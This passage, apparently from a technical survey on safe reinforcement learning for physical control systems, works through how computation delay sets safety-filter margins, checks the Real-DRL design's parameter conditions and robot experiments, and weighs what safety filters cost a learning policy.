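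The first term is the rate at which h falls without disturbances. The second subtracts the rate at which the filter allows h to fall, and the third adds the most that a disturbance of size d can contribute. The barrier condition therefore holds for every allowed disturbance when the residual r is at most 0, and a more negative r means more slack.

The filter measures the state, starts computing and applies the result exactly T seconds later. If the solver finishes early, the result waits. Meanwhile the old action stays in force and the state moves on, which leads to the following requirements:

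1. The old action must stay safe until the new one replaces it. If its residual can rise by at most a per second, it must be no higher than −aT when the computation starts.
2. The new action must suit a state that nobody has measured yet. If its residual can rise by at most b per second during the computation, an action chosen with r ≤ −δ will have r ≤ −δ + bT when it takes effect.
3. The new action will itself have to last through the next computation. When it takes effect, its residual must therefore be below −aT, by at least a small amount κ that gives the filter time to notice that a new computation is due.

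Together these require −δ + bT < −aT − κ, or

(a + b)T + κ < δ < δ_feas.

Here δ is a safety margin, not the failure probability from the section on model error. The upper limit δ_feas is the largest margin that the available actions can supply in every state of the safe set. If δ exceeds δ_feas, the tightened condition has no solution in some states. A slow computer can therefore make a guarantee impossible, even on a plant that the actuators could keep safe if the computer were faster.

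Ogri and colleagues simulated 120 seconds of a spacecraft's approach to a target in orbit. The spacecraft started about 9 metres away, almost on the edge of the safe set. They set T = 0.05 seconds and κ = 0.001, and found numerically that a = b = 0.134 and δ_feas ≈ 0.0163. The condition then requires δ to lie between 0.0144 and 0.0163, and they chose 0.0153.

| Controller | Lowest h | Highest residual | Optimisations solved |
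|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −0.606 | 0.358 | 0 |
| Filter every 0.05 s, no margin | 0.00001 | 0.0041 | 2,401 |
| Filter every 0.05 s, with margin | 0.00001 | −0.0116 | 2,401 |
| Event-triggered filter, with margin | 0.00001 | −0.0056 | 142 |

Without a filter, the spacecraft left the safe set. With the filter that had no margin, it stayed in the safe set but broke the barrier condition, as the positive residual shows, so its safety was no longer guaranteed. (The lowest h, 0.00001, is the starting value.) The barrier condition is stricter than safety requires, so breaking it briefly doesn't necessarily take the spacecraft out of the safe set. Both filters with a margin satisfied the barrier condition throughout.

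The event-triggered filter starts a computation only when one of two accumulators modelled on neurons reaches a threshold. Each accumulator fills while it receives an input signal and slowly leaks. The safety accumulator fills as the held action's slack runs low, and the other fills as that action drifts too far from the main controller's desired action. The safety accumulator started only 4 of the 142 computations. Ogri and colleagues point out that the 94 per cent reduction is specific to this trajectory, disturbance and tuning.

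The published figures also show how little room is left. By a calculation that is not in the paper, the longest delay for which any δ satisfies the condition is

T = (δ_feas − κ)/(a + b) = (0.0163 − 0.001)/0.268 ≈ 0.057 seconds.

The simulation uses 50 of those 57 milliseconds, so a solver that took 15 per cent longer would have no valid margin. If the true growth rates a and b were 10 per cent higher than the values found by numerical search, the condition would require a δ of at least 0.0157, and the chosen value would be too small. The theory also assumes that the filter receives the exact state, so the same narrow range would have to cover any sensing error.

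### Predicting the state ahead

The limits in the first half of this section assume that the learner's actions during the delay could be anything. Often the computer has a record of these actions, because it issued them and they are still on their way to the actuator. It can then predict the state in which a new action will take effect, and check the action against that state.

On the balancing machine, the known pushes drop out of the uncertainty and only the model error remains. Over k steps, it can shift the lean from its predicted value by at most 0.1 + 0.11 + 0.121 and so on, which adds up to 1.1^k − 1 degrees. The predicted lean must therefore stay within

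4 − (1.1^k − 1) = 5 − 1.1^k,

and a full push from the backup is just strong enough to hold it there. For three steps the limit is 3.67 degrees, compared with 1.51 under the worst-action rule. For six steps, where that rule leaves nothing, it is still 3.23 degrees. For this to work, the monitor must check every action before it joins the queue, since nobody can recall it afterwards.

Prediction also helps a backup whose readings are always late. The delay margin covers a single late takeover, but a delay inside the backup's control loop affects every later step. Suppose the backup u = −0.6x always uses a lean reading that is two steps old. Near upright, it pushes too long in one direction and then too long in the other, and the swings grow by about 0.4 per cent per step until the motor reaches its limit. The original proof of invariance no longer applies. The engineers can either certify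 a gentler backup with the delay included or have the backup act on a predicted lean.

*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) combines prediction with margins for sampling and sensing. Its filter stores the actions that have not yet taken effect and uses them to simulate the plant until the new action takes effect. It then takes the set of states the plant could reach from there within one sampling period, enlarges it to cover possible estimation errors, and requires the barrier condition to hold for the whole set. If no action satisfies this near the edge, the backup acts instead.

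A test of the barrier condition required a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, to stay within half a metre of its starting point. A filter without margins kept it there at 40 updates per second but failed at 20, and also failed when the actions arrived 30 milliseconds late. The version with margins for sampling and estimation errors kept the vehicle inside the limit.

In this scheme, errors must not grow while the prediction runs, so Singletary and colleagues add an inner feedback loop that keeps two copies of the vehicle from drifting apart when they receive the same commands. The tube correction in the previous section does the same for the balancing machine. Such an inner loop must itself avoid the delay, for example by running on the motor's own controller.

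### A delay nobody knows exactly

Prediction relies on the right value for the delay. In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) simulated a car with automatic cruise control approaching a slower vehicle, with an accelerator and brakes that respond 1.2 seconds late. A filter that ignored the delay broke the limits on both following distance and braking force. With an exact prediction, the car behaved as if there were no delay, except that each command went out 1.2 seconds earlier.

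When the filter was set for a delay of only 0.6 seconds, the car broke the distance limit again. A more robust version added a margin that is largest near the edge of the safe set and shrinks further inside, and it kept the car within both limits despite the same wrong estimate. The car is guaranteed to stay in the safe set if the prediction error stays below a threshold set by the margin. Otherwise, the theory guarantees only that the car stays in a somewhat larger set, which may include following distances that are too short. No filter can affect the first 1.2 seconds, because the commands for that period have already been sent, so the proof assumes that they are safe.

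On the balancing machine, an unnoticed extra step of delay can shift the lean by up to 1 degree near the edge, three times the 0.33 degrees by which model error can throw off a three-step prediction. Measuring the delay accurately can therefore help a prediction-based method more than improving the plant model.

*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) describes a filter that doesn't estimate the delay. The filter predicts the state after the proposed action is held constant for a chosen number of steps, and checks that state. If this horizon is longer than the delay, the action takes effect within the horizon and the filter can correct the action in time. In a simulation with a delay of one step, a one-step horizon failed and a three-step horizon kept the system within all its limits. In another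 simulation, of a small two-rotor aircraft whose tilting motion the filter didn't model, a horizon of 40 milliseconds was too short, but 100 milliseconds for horizontal motion and 400 for vertical motion were enough.

Even though the delay is unmodeled, the engineers still need an upper limit on it to choose the horizon. The method also applies only to linear models. The filter's prediction won't match what happens, because the controller will choose a new action at the next step.

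If the plant shares its surroundings with people or other vehicles, stored actions determine only part of what happens next. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) models this as a game between the controller and its environment. A car that sees a pedestrian with a delay must choose actions that are safe for every place the pedestrian could have reached since. The paper's algorithm first finds the states from which the controller could avoid unsafe states forever if there were no delay. It then adds one step of delay at a time and discards states from which the controller can no longer guarantee safety. For each remaining state, it must work out which actions are safe for every possible sequence of queued actions, so the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the delay.

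In a driving simulator with half-second steps, preparing a safety filter's rules for a crossing with another car took 13 seconds for a one-step delay, 48 seconds for two steps and 167 seconds for three. The filter prevented collisions in every scenario tested, braking earlier as the delay grew. In a separate grid-world task, a robot's average score fell from 42.5 without delay to 26.8 with a three-step delay.

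### Can anyone know the longest computation time?

All these margins need an upper limit on the response time, and computation time is the hardest component to bound. Its upper limit, called the worst-case execution time, depends on the program, the processor and whatever else is running on the processor.

As with model error, testing gives only a statistical answer. After 100,000 solves without a missed deadline, the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000, or about two missed deadlines an hour at 20 solves per second. An average solve time is even less useful. In one simulation by Wabersich and colleagues, a filter for a chain of five pendulums took 3.4 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 milliseconds. Both figures are small for a controller that acts every 100 milliseconds, but they don't show how long the slowest solve could take.

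The running time of a simple program is easier to bound. In the electric-motor test, the lookup table took between 14.5 and 23.7 microseconds on average, depending on the tuning, and its calculated maximum over all regions is 28 microseconds. That leaves about 122 of the available 150 microseconds for reading the sensors and driving the motor. Lookup tables of this kind suit small plants, because the number of regions usually grows quickly with the number of variables and limits.

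A neural network that imitates the filter also performs the same operations every time, and its main advantage is the predictable running time that results. When Wabersich and colleagues tried this for steering a car, the time per step fell only from 5.95 to 5.47 milliseconds. The safety guarantee is also weaker, because the plant may leave the safe set by an amount that depends on the network's approximation error.

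The fixed-step algorithm by Autenrieb and colleagues lies between these. With n actuators, it passes through at most 2n points at which an actuator reaches or leaves a limit. They state that this bounds the amount of arithmetic but not the running time on a particular processor. Bounding the running time requires analysing the compiled program, including how the processor handles rounding and exceptional values such as infinities.

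The best solution is probably to make the safety argument independent of the optimiser. A timer sets a deadline, and if the optimiser misses it, the actuator receives the backup's action instead. The stored plans of predictive certification already work this way. Engineers then need a time limit only for the timer, the backup and the signal path. For a backup such as −0.6x, the computation is one multiplication and a comparison with the motor's limits. The backup also needs processor time that no other program can take. If the learning policy trains on the same processor, a heavy update could delay the backup when the plant needs it, so it is a good idea to run the two in isolated parts of the chip, as Nesti and colleagues did.

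## Reserving a fixed share of the safety set: the Real-DRL design

The delay margins in the previous section require a recoverable region, a limit on the response time and a model of the learner's worst action. A much simpler rule needs only the safety limits. The engineer picks a fraction η between 0 and 1, and the learning policy may act while every safety variable is within η times its limit. If z_i is a safety variable, such as the position of a cart, and c_i is its limit, the rule is

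|z_i| < η × c_i for every i.

Mao and colleagues build Real-DRL on this rule. DRL stands for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. In one experiment, a cart must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its track while balancing a pole within 1 radian of upright. With η = 0.7, the learner controls the cart out to 0.7 metres and 0.7 radians, and the backup takes over beyond that. They intend the margin between these limits and the safety limits to cover the response time.

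The rule is weak because it scales the safety set and ignores how the plant moves. If η = 0.7 is applied to the 40 metres between the car and the lorry, the learner may drive the first 28 metres, which leaves 12 for braking. That is just enough at 50 km/h if the brakes act at once, but at 72 km/h the car needs 25 metres. On the balancing machine, whose limit is 6 degrees, η = 0.7 lets the learner reach 4.2 degrees, which is outside the recoverable region. By the delay calculation, η can be at most 0.51 with one step of delay and 0.25 with the full 220 milliseconds.

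### One takeover, step by step

Real-DRL's monitor compares every measurement with the scaled limits. When the state s(k) at step k has crossed one of them, the backup does the following:

1. It updates its linear model, the matrices A and B, for the measured state. For a walking robot, these depend on how the body is tilted.
2. It sets a target, χ·s(k), where χ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With χ = 0.3 and the cart at 0.7 metres, the target position is 0.21 metres.
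3. It defines a patch around the target, which contains the states whose safety variables differ from the target's by less than θ times their limits.
4. It solves a set of LMIs for an ellipsoid inside the patch and a gain F_k that keeps the plant in that ellipsoid. The main inequality is the one derived earlier for offline certificates.
5. It applies the action F_k × (s − χ·s(k)) until the plant is back inside the scaled limits.

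Real-DRL recomputes the backup because a linear model fits best near the state for which it was made. The error bound then has to hold only in the patch. When Mao and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot on ground strewn with stones, a backup with a fixed model couldn't keep the robot safe, but the updated version could, even when the robot received sudden kicks.

The drawback is that the certificate is computed only when the backup takes over. The safety theorem holds if the LMIs have a solution, but it doesn't prove that they have one at every state where a takeover can occur. At 4.2 degrees on the balancing machine, no backup can guarantee recovery, so no valid solution exists. An engineer who certifies a region offline would find this out before running the machine.

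Where recovery is possible, the method can work well. Let the learner reach 3 degrees, so that η = 0.5, and let χ = 0.3. The target is then 0.9 degrees. With the gain −0.2, the backup pushes with

u = −0.2(x − 0.9),

which stays within the motor's limits up to 2.5 degrees either side of the target. From a lean of 3 degrees, the worst next lean is 2.98. If the worst errors continue, the machine settles at 2.8 degrees, which is inside the learner's region.

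Even without model error, the machine settles at 1.8 degrees instead of at the target. Holding a lean of 0.9 degrees takes a steady push of −0.09, but the formula gives no push at that angle. The design counts this missing push as part of the model error, so the error bound must cover it too.

The algorithm returns control to the learner as soon as a measurement is back inside the scaled limits. In the example this takes one step, and the learner can immediately push the machine out again. In an earlier version of the design, *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024), the backup stayed in charge for ten steps on a real robot. That version's monitor switched to the backup when xᵀPx reached 0.65, about 81 per cent of the way to the edge of an ellipsoid. According to the model, the linear controller paired with that ellipsoid would keep the plant inside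 it, so this boundary reflected the plant's dynamics, which the scaled limits don't.

In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025) replaced the ellipsoid with scaled limits (η = 0.7), kept the ten-step period, and gave the same reason for the strip.

### What the parameters must satisfy

The theorem in Real-DRL places two conditions on the parameters. The first is

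η < θ + χη < 1.

The right-hand part keeps the patch inside the safety set, since the target lies at most χη of the way to any limit and the patch extends θ further. The left-hand part, which is the same as (1 − χ)η < θ, ensures that the plant starts inside the patch, since at takeover it is (1 − χ)η away from the target, measured as a share of the limit.

The second condition concerns model error. The design assumes that the error h at each step satisfies hᵀP_k h ≤ κ, where P_k is the matrix of the new ellipsoid. Let α and φ be the constants from the ellipsoid method, and define

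r = (1 + φ)κ / ((1 − α)φ).

In the long run, model error can keep eᵀP_k e as high as r, where e is the distance from the target. The condition is

r < (1 − χ)²η² / θ².

This condition ensures the plant ends up closer to the target than it was at takeover, and therefore inside the learner's region. If it fails, the backup may keep the plant safe without ever returning control to the learner.

Mao and colleagues state that their parameters satisfy both conditions. The table shows a check of this claim using the values printed in the 30 October 2025 version of the paper, which does not include the calculation. For the real robot, the paper gives η = 0.6 where it describes the backup and η = 0.3 where it describes the learner, so the table includes both.

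| Plant | η | θ + χη | r | Upper limit on r | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.96 | holds | holds |
| Real robot | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 1.96 | fails | holds |
| Real robot | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.49 | holds | fails |
| Simulated robot | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 2.89 | fails | holds |

Only the cart-pole passes. With η = 0.6, the real robot's patch reaches at most 48 per cent of the way to a limit, but the backup takes over at 60 per cent, so the robot is already outside the region for which the theorem certifies the backup. With η = 0.3, the robot starts inside the patch, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it returns to the learner's region.

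The March 2025 version required only θ + χη < 1, which every row of the table satisfies, so the robots' values may predate the stricter condition. A wider patch would fix them. For the real robot, θ = 0.45 with η = 0.6 gives 0.63 for the first condition and an upper limit on r of 0.87, so both conditions hold if κ still covers the model error in the larger patch.

There is a further problem in the LMIs themselves, and it affects the cart-pole too. One of them is meant to ensure that the ellipsoid contains the plant at takeover. As printed, it requires

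Q_k ≻ n × diag(s(k))²,

where Q_k is the inverse of P_k, n is the number of state variables, and diag(s(k)) is the matrix with the state's entries on its diagonal. This measures the state from rest, whereas the ellipsoid is centred on the target. Another inequality keeps the ellipsoid within the patch, which limits its size. For a takeover with the cart at 0.7 metres, the entry of Q_k for position must be more than 4 × 0.7² = 1.96 and less than 0.5² = 0.25. No matrix satisfies both.

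The same conflict rules out the balancing machine's backup, although that backup demonstrably works. The entry would have to be more than 9, while a patch with θ = 0.42 limits it to about 6.4. The repair is to measure from the target, with e(k) = s(k) − χ·s(k), and require

[1, e(k)ᵀ ; e(k), Q_k] ≻ 0,

which is also an LMI. The backup functioned in the experiments, so the software presumably solved something other than the printed inequalities. But then the printed theorem isn't a proof about that software.

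### The strip measured in milliseconds

Neither condition includes a delay. The proof assumes that the backup acts at the moment of takeover, on the same state it used to compute its gain. But the paper's switching equations start the backup one step later, which leaves the learner in control for a step that the proof doesn't cover.

Solving the LMIs also takes time. Mao and colleagues wrote a solver in C and compared it with a standard Python package on the simulated robot's LMIs. Both robots sample their state 30 times a second, or every 33 milliseconds.

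| Computer | C solver | Python solver |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop, 5.4 GHz | 14 ms | 49 ms |
| Mini PC, 4.7 GHz | 33 ms | 62 ms |
| Jetson AGX Orin, 2.2 GHz | 36 ms | 138 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 4, 1.5 GHz | 150 ms | 509 ms |

The paper calls solve times of 10 to 40 milliseconds negligible, but 40 milliseconds is longer than a sampling period. Only the desktop finishes comfortably within one period, and only with the C solver. The Jetson, the sort of computer a robot would carry, overruns slightly, and the Raspberry Pi needs four and a half periods. In the real-robot experiment, a desktop computer solved the LMIs in Python. The table doesn't report the maximum solve time.

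Cao and colleagues hide much of this delay by running the solver continuously on the latest measurement, so a gain is ready whenever the monitor requests one. They warn that the system could otherwise lose control. However, that gain was computed for a state at least one solve time old, and the plant may since have left the corresponding ellipsoid. They also write that their LMIs account for delay, but the inequalities in their theorem contain no delay term.

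The real robot could go from inside the learner's region to outside the safety set between two measurements. Its speed must stay within 0.6 metres per second of the command, and with η = 0.6, the strip is 0.24 metres per second wide. The backup may accelerate the robot at up to 10 metres per second squared. If the learner can do the same, the robot can cross the strip in 24 milliseconds, which is less than one sampling period.

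η would have to be at most 0.44 to cover one period at that acceleration. Over two periods, the speed could change by 0.67 metres per second, which is more than the whole limit, so no value of η would be small enough. The guarantee has to cover this worst case, even though a real learner rarely accelerates at full strength in the wrong direction and the legs may not be able to produce that acceleration.

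The cart-pole's parameters leave almost no room for late detection. In the proof, takeover happens exactly on the boundary, at 0.7 metres, but a sampled system first detects the crossing after the cart has passed that point. The first condition holds only if the cart's position at takeover is at most θ/(1 − χ) = 0.714 of the limit, which is 1.4 centimetres past the boundary. At 50 samples a second, a cart moving faster than about 0.7 metres per second can cover that distance between samples. The safety set doesn't limit speed, so the scaled limits don't prevent this.

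### Correcting for a large mismatch

The bound κ allows only small model errors. For the real robot, κ = 0.01 limits the error in one step to a tenth of the ellipsoid's half-width in any direction. The ellipsoid extends at most 0.18 metres per second in speed, so the model's speed prediction may be off by at most 0.018 metres per second per step. A kick that changes the robot's speed by 0.1 metres per second within one step produces an error more than five times this limit.

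Mao and colleagues therefore add a check while the backup is in control. After each step it compares the measured state with the predicted one and estimates the model error h. If hᵀP_k h exceeds κ, the backup adds a correction to its next action:

(BᵀB + λI)⁻¹Bᵀ(e − ê),

where e is the measured distance from the target, ê is the predicted one, and λ is a small positive number that ensures the inverse exists. The formula finds the action whose effect comes closest to the observed error.

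The formula as printed has the wrong sign. Suppose an off-centre load pushes the balancing machine 0.1 degrees further than predicted at every step. The formula then adds another 0.1 degrees in the same direction, which doubles the error. Subtracting the correction would cancel the load's effect.

With the sign reversed, the method suits persistent errors, such as those caused by a steady load or a slope. It assumes the next error will resemble the last one, so it can't undo a kick that has already happened. It can only cancel errors that the actuators can counteract, and the corrected action may exceed their limits. The safety theorem doesn't cover the corrected backup.

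### A real robot learning indoors

The main physical test used a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. Mao and colleagues first trained a policy in a simulator to walk at 0.6 metres per second. They then set the real robot's target speed to 0.35 metres per second, to test the policy in conditions it hadn't been trained on. The safety set allowed deviations of up to 0.6 metres per second in speed and 12 centimetres in body height. Each episode lasted 15 seconds.

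The Real-DRL paper compares its method with Phy-DRL, an earlier method that adds a network's output to the action of a fixed model-based controller. Two versions of Phy-DRL were trained in a simulator with random delays and friction. One then ran on the real robot without further learning, and the other continued learning there without a backup. Of the three, only Real-DRL kept the robot within its limits.

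To test what the policy had learned, the researchers switched off the backup in episodes 1 and 20. By episode 20, after 300 seconds of experience, the robot walked safely under the policy alone. Cao and colleagues had reported the same result for the 2024 version, also after 20 episodes of 15 seconds.

Further tests combined random noise in the learner's actions with one or two other disturbances: payloads of about 4 pounds dropped on the robot's back, kicks, sideways pushes and a fault that interrupted the control software. The robot stayed safe in all three combinations. The interruption is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing delay, but the paper doesn't report how long it lasted. The evidence is trajectories and videos with no count of trials, so it can't be used to estimate how often the method fails.

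### Rough ground, ice and a cart

In the second experiment, a simulated Unitree Go2 robot had to reach four waypoints without falling or hitting an obstacle. The ground changed from flat to uneven and had unexpected patches of ice. Real-DRL learned from scratch, and the researchers selected policies for comparison after 4,500 episodes.

The five alternatives to Real-DRL were Phy-DRL, CLF-DRL, Neural Simplex, runtime assurance, and Real-DRL's backup on its own. CLF-DRL trains a network with a reward based on a Lyapunov function. Neural Simplex and runtime assurance both pair a learner with a backup whose model is fixed.

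| Controller | Waypoints reached | Outcome | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL | 0 | fell | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | 1 | hit an obstacle | – | – |
| Runtime assurance | 2 | fell | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | 2 | hit an obstacle | – | – |
| Backup alone | 4 | finished | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | 4 | finished | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

With the learner, the robot was 18 per cent faster and used 19 per cent less energy than with the backup alone. The backup could already finish the course, so the learner improved performance rather than making it possible to finish. The two designs with fixed models failed, which is also consistent with the result on stony ground and suggests that updating the model matters a great deal.

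However, the table gives one outcome per controller, and such outcomes can vary. In a similar comparison by Cai and colleagues in March 2025, Phy-DRL finished the course after the same number of episodes. Their own method still hit an obstacle in a test after 1,500 episodes. The collision doesn't contradict the theorem, because their safety set covered only speed and body height, and a robot can stay within those limits and still hit a tree.

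The choice of limits also affects the Go2 results. The safety set allowed body height to differ from the command by up to 0.6 metres. If the commanded height was 0.3 metres, as in the March experiments, a robot lying on the ground would satisfy this limit, so height would never trigger the backup. Protection against falls would then depend on the other limits, such as the one on pitch.

The cart-pole experiments tested how the learner uses the backup's experience. Real-DRL stores the backup's actions and the learner's own in separate memories. Each training batch draws on both, and the backup's share grows as the plant nears danger. With V = sᵀPs as the measure of danger (0 at rest and 1 at the edge of the largest ellipsoid in the safety set), the share is

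a × V + b, up to a maximum of 1.

For the cart-pole, a = 10 and b = 0.1, so the share rises from 10 per cent of the batch at rest to all of it once V reaches 0.09. For the simulated robot, a = 0.01 and b = 0.05, so the share barely changes with danger, staying between 5 and 6 per cent.

In one experiment, Mao and colleagues ran 90 per cent of the training on one surface and 10 per cent on another with very different friction, then tested the policies on the rarer surface with the backup switched off. Policies trained from two memories stayed safe, while those trained from a single shared memory did not. In another experiment, removing the backup's experience from training made learning slower and less stable.

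Real-DRL's reward may explain why these results differ from the earlier finding by Phan and colleagues that policies trained only on a backup's replacement actions remained unsafe. Real-DRL's learner also receives a Lyapunov-based reward that falls when the plant moves away from rest, so it learns from its own bad actions as well as from the backup's good ones.

In the cart-pole runs, the backup's share of control fell over 100 episodes, and the backup rarely acted after episode 50. When the researchers switched it off in episode 5, the policy already kept the cart and pole within their limits from five random starting states. By episode 50, the policy also held them much closer to the centre. The researchers kept η at 0.7 throughout, so the backup intervened less because the policy had improved.

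### Without the strip, in a forest

*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, August 2026) presents the successor, CogRun, which runs entirely on a Jetson computer carried by the robot. CogRun removes the strip, so its monitor switches to the backup when the state leaves the safety set itself. The limits now include the margin by requiring the robot to stay 1.2 metres from obstacles, so a violation isn't yet a collision.

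Before any switch, CogRun also mixes the network's action with a weighted average of the backup's past actions in similar situations. The weight on the backup's actions is V, capped at 1, so they count for more as the robot nears the edge. (The paper calls this weight η, but it is unrelated to the scaled limits.) This mixing isn't proven safe, because an average of actions that were safe in other states may not be safe in the current one.

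The backup runs 200 times a second and the learner 20 times, on separate processors, which shortens the wait for the next backup action to 5 milliseconds. In one of the two forest tasks, the backup includes Real-DRL's model-based controller. If that controller still solves the same LMIs, which took 36 milliseconds on this type of computer, each new gain arrives about seven backup steps after the measurement it's based on.

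In that task, a real four-legged robot learned to turn camera images directly into movements on a forest path. Each method had 20 runs. Model predictive shielding, one of the alternatives, predicts whether a backup could still recover the robot. A dead zone is a place the robot can reach but can't handle safely.

| Method | Lost balance | Collided | Entered a dead zone | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
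| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Model predictive shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

Real-DRL therefore lost balance or collided in 9 of 20 runs, although its theorem guarantees safety at every stage of learning. Two of its three authors took part in this study, so a misunderstanding of the method is unlikely to explain the failures. The forest probably violated the theorem's assumptions, since a leaf-covered hole can produce a far larger model error than κ allows. CogRun had no falls or collisions in 20 runs, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

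The comparison can't show whether a strip is useful, because CogRun also differs from Real-DRL in its training, its blending of actions and the speed of its backup. None of the experiments with the scaled limits varies η alone. Testing the strip would mean running one plant with a known delay at several values of η and counting how often the plant leaves the safety set at each.

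## What the margin costs the learning policy

A delay margin keeps the learning policy out of states from which the backup could still have recovered the plant. Engineers can measure the cost in four ways:

1. How much of the recoverable region the learner loses.
2. The intervention rate, which is the share of time in which the backup or safety filter overrides the learner.
3. Which data the learner never collects, because it can't try certain actions in certain states.
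4. How much less reward the trained policy earns than the best safe policy.

The table shows the loss of region for the balancing machine, whose recoverable region extends 4 degrees either side of upright. It also covers a learner that controls ten such machines at once, where the machines don't affect each other.

| Steps of delay | Exploration limit | Range left, one machine | Volume left, ten machines | Measurements needed |
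|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4° | 100% | 100% | 1× |
| 1 | 3.09° | 77% | 8% | 1.7× |
| 2 | 2.26° | 57% | 0.3% | 3.1× |
| 3 | 1.51° | 38% | 0.006% | 7× |

The last column concerns how much data engineers would need from the learner's records to measure how fast the lean grows without correction, a factor of 1.1 per step in the model. An error in that factor has a larger effect at larger leans, so measurements near upright give little information about it. If the leans are spread evenly up to a limit c, the number of noisy measurements needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/c². Three steps of delay lower the limit enough that the learner needs seven times as many measurements.

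These figures are counts of states, but the learner also loses actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares shields, which are safety filters for plants with finitely many states, by the share of actions they allow. On the balancing machine, a monitor that checks each push before the motor applies it allows 89 per cent of the combinations of lean and push in the recoverable region, if nothing else causes delay. A switch based on the state alone allows 77 per cent.

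The intervention rate depends on the policy as well as on the margin, as the Real-DRL cart-pole runs showed.

### Most of the lost volume may be useless

With ten machines and one step of delay, the margin removes 92 per cent of the volume. The lost states are those in which at least one machine leans more than 3.09 degrees, and a policy meant to keep all ten upright has little need to enter them. With three steps of delay, a good policy for this task still works well within the remaining 1.51 degrees, so the margin does not reduce its final performance.

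On a different task, the same margin can reduce performance substantially. For example, a vehicle that speeds up by leaning forward accelerates roughly in proportion to its lean, so its fastest policy runs at the edge of the region. One step of delay reduces its maximum acceleration by about 23 per cent, and three steps reduce it by 62 per cent.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, simulated a task of this second kind. An object on a line had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward was highest 2 units away, so the best safe policy brakes as late as possible and stops at the limit. The exact solution earned a return of −219.4, and a policy trained with their learned filter earned −220.6. Another filter used a simpler model in which the speed can change instantly. At a cautious setting, it lowered the return to −241.4, about 10 per cent worse than the exact solution.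 At a looser setting, the return rose to −187.5, but the object left the safety set in every run. Comparing returns therefore only makes sense between equally safe filters.

In another experiment, a simulated humanoid robot learned to walk at a commanded speed while keeping its whole body out of an area reserved for people. Without a filter, it stayed out in 80 per cent of runs. With the learned filter, it stayed out in 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return. A filter based on a control barrier function, at its most cautious setting, was just as safe but kept only 86 per cent of that return.

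In a harder version, the robot was pushed at the start of each run. The learned filter raised the share of safe runs from 22 to 85 per cent, but the return fell from 123 to 80 because the robot fell away from the people instead of keeping its balance. The cautious barrier filter was safe in 84.5 per cent of runs with a return of 115.5, so the learned filter was safer by only about half a percentage point, and its return was 35.5 lower. Neither result includes a delay margin, and the learned filter has no formal guarantee.

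### When a filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that a perfect filter doesn't reduce the performance a learner can eventually reach. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. Here, an action is safe if it keeps the plant in the largest region where any controller could keep it.

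The filter leaves the best safe policy unchanged, so a learner that trains with the filter can match that policy. The learner can't do better, because any policy it learns is safe once filtered.

A delay margin breaks the assumption because it makes the monitor override actions that would have been safe. But the first half of the argument still holds for policies that never leave the exploration region. The margin therefore lowers long-run performance by at most the difference in performance between the best safe policy and the best policy that stays inside the exploration region. For machines that only have to stay upright, that difference is close to zero. The result assumes that training eventually finds the best policy, and it doesn't establish how long that takes.

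A filter can even speed up learning. In one simulation, a small car earned reward for driving fast around a circle inside four walls. With a filter that simulated the backup's response before each action, the car never hit a wall in five training runs. It also learned faster and ended with a higher return than a car trained without a filter. The unfiltered car's episodes ended whenever it hit a wall, so it had less useful driving to learn from. On a second task, driving to a goal, the walls got in the way less often and the filter had less effect on learning speed.

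*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that, in a grid world with lava, the shielded learners earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded learner eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but kept falling in throughout training.

### Whose action goes into the record

Suppose the balancing machine leans 3.8 degrees and the learner proposes a push of 0.3 in the direction of the lean. The filter applies −0.28 instead, and the machine stays safe. There are several ways to record this step for training.

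If the record pairs the learner's own proposal with the good outcome, the learner finds that pushing outward at 3.8 degrees works well, which is true only while the filter is in place. If the record contains the filter's push instead, the learner gets correct information about −0.28 but never finds out that 0.3 was a mistake. Attaching a penalty to the proposal provides that information.

In the largest comparison of these choices, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies on a pendulum and on two- and three-dimensional versions of a spacecraft docking task. They varied the training algorithm, the type of backup or filter, and what went into the record, and repeated each combination with ten random seeds. They tested every policy with and without the backup.

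The table shows results for two-dimensional docking, where a backup controller takes over at the edge of a precomputed region. The training algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which learns only from actions that its current policy chose. The last column is the average number of overrides divided by the average run length.

| Training | Docked, backup on | Docked, backup off | Steps overridden, backup on |
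|---|---|---|---|
| No backup, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 60% |
| No backup, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 0.1% |
| Backup, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 69% |
| Backup, penalty for overrides | 88% | 89% | 0.2% |
| Backup, its action recorded | 0% | 0% | 100% |

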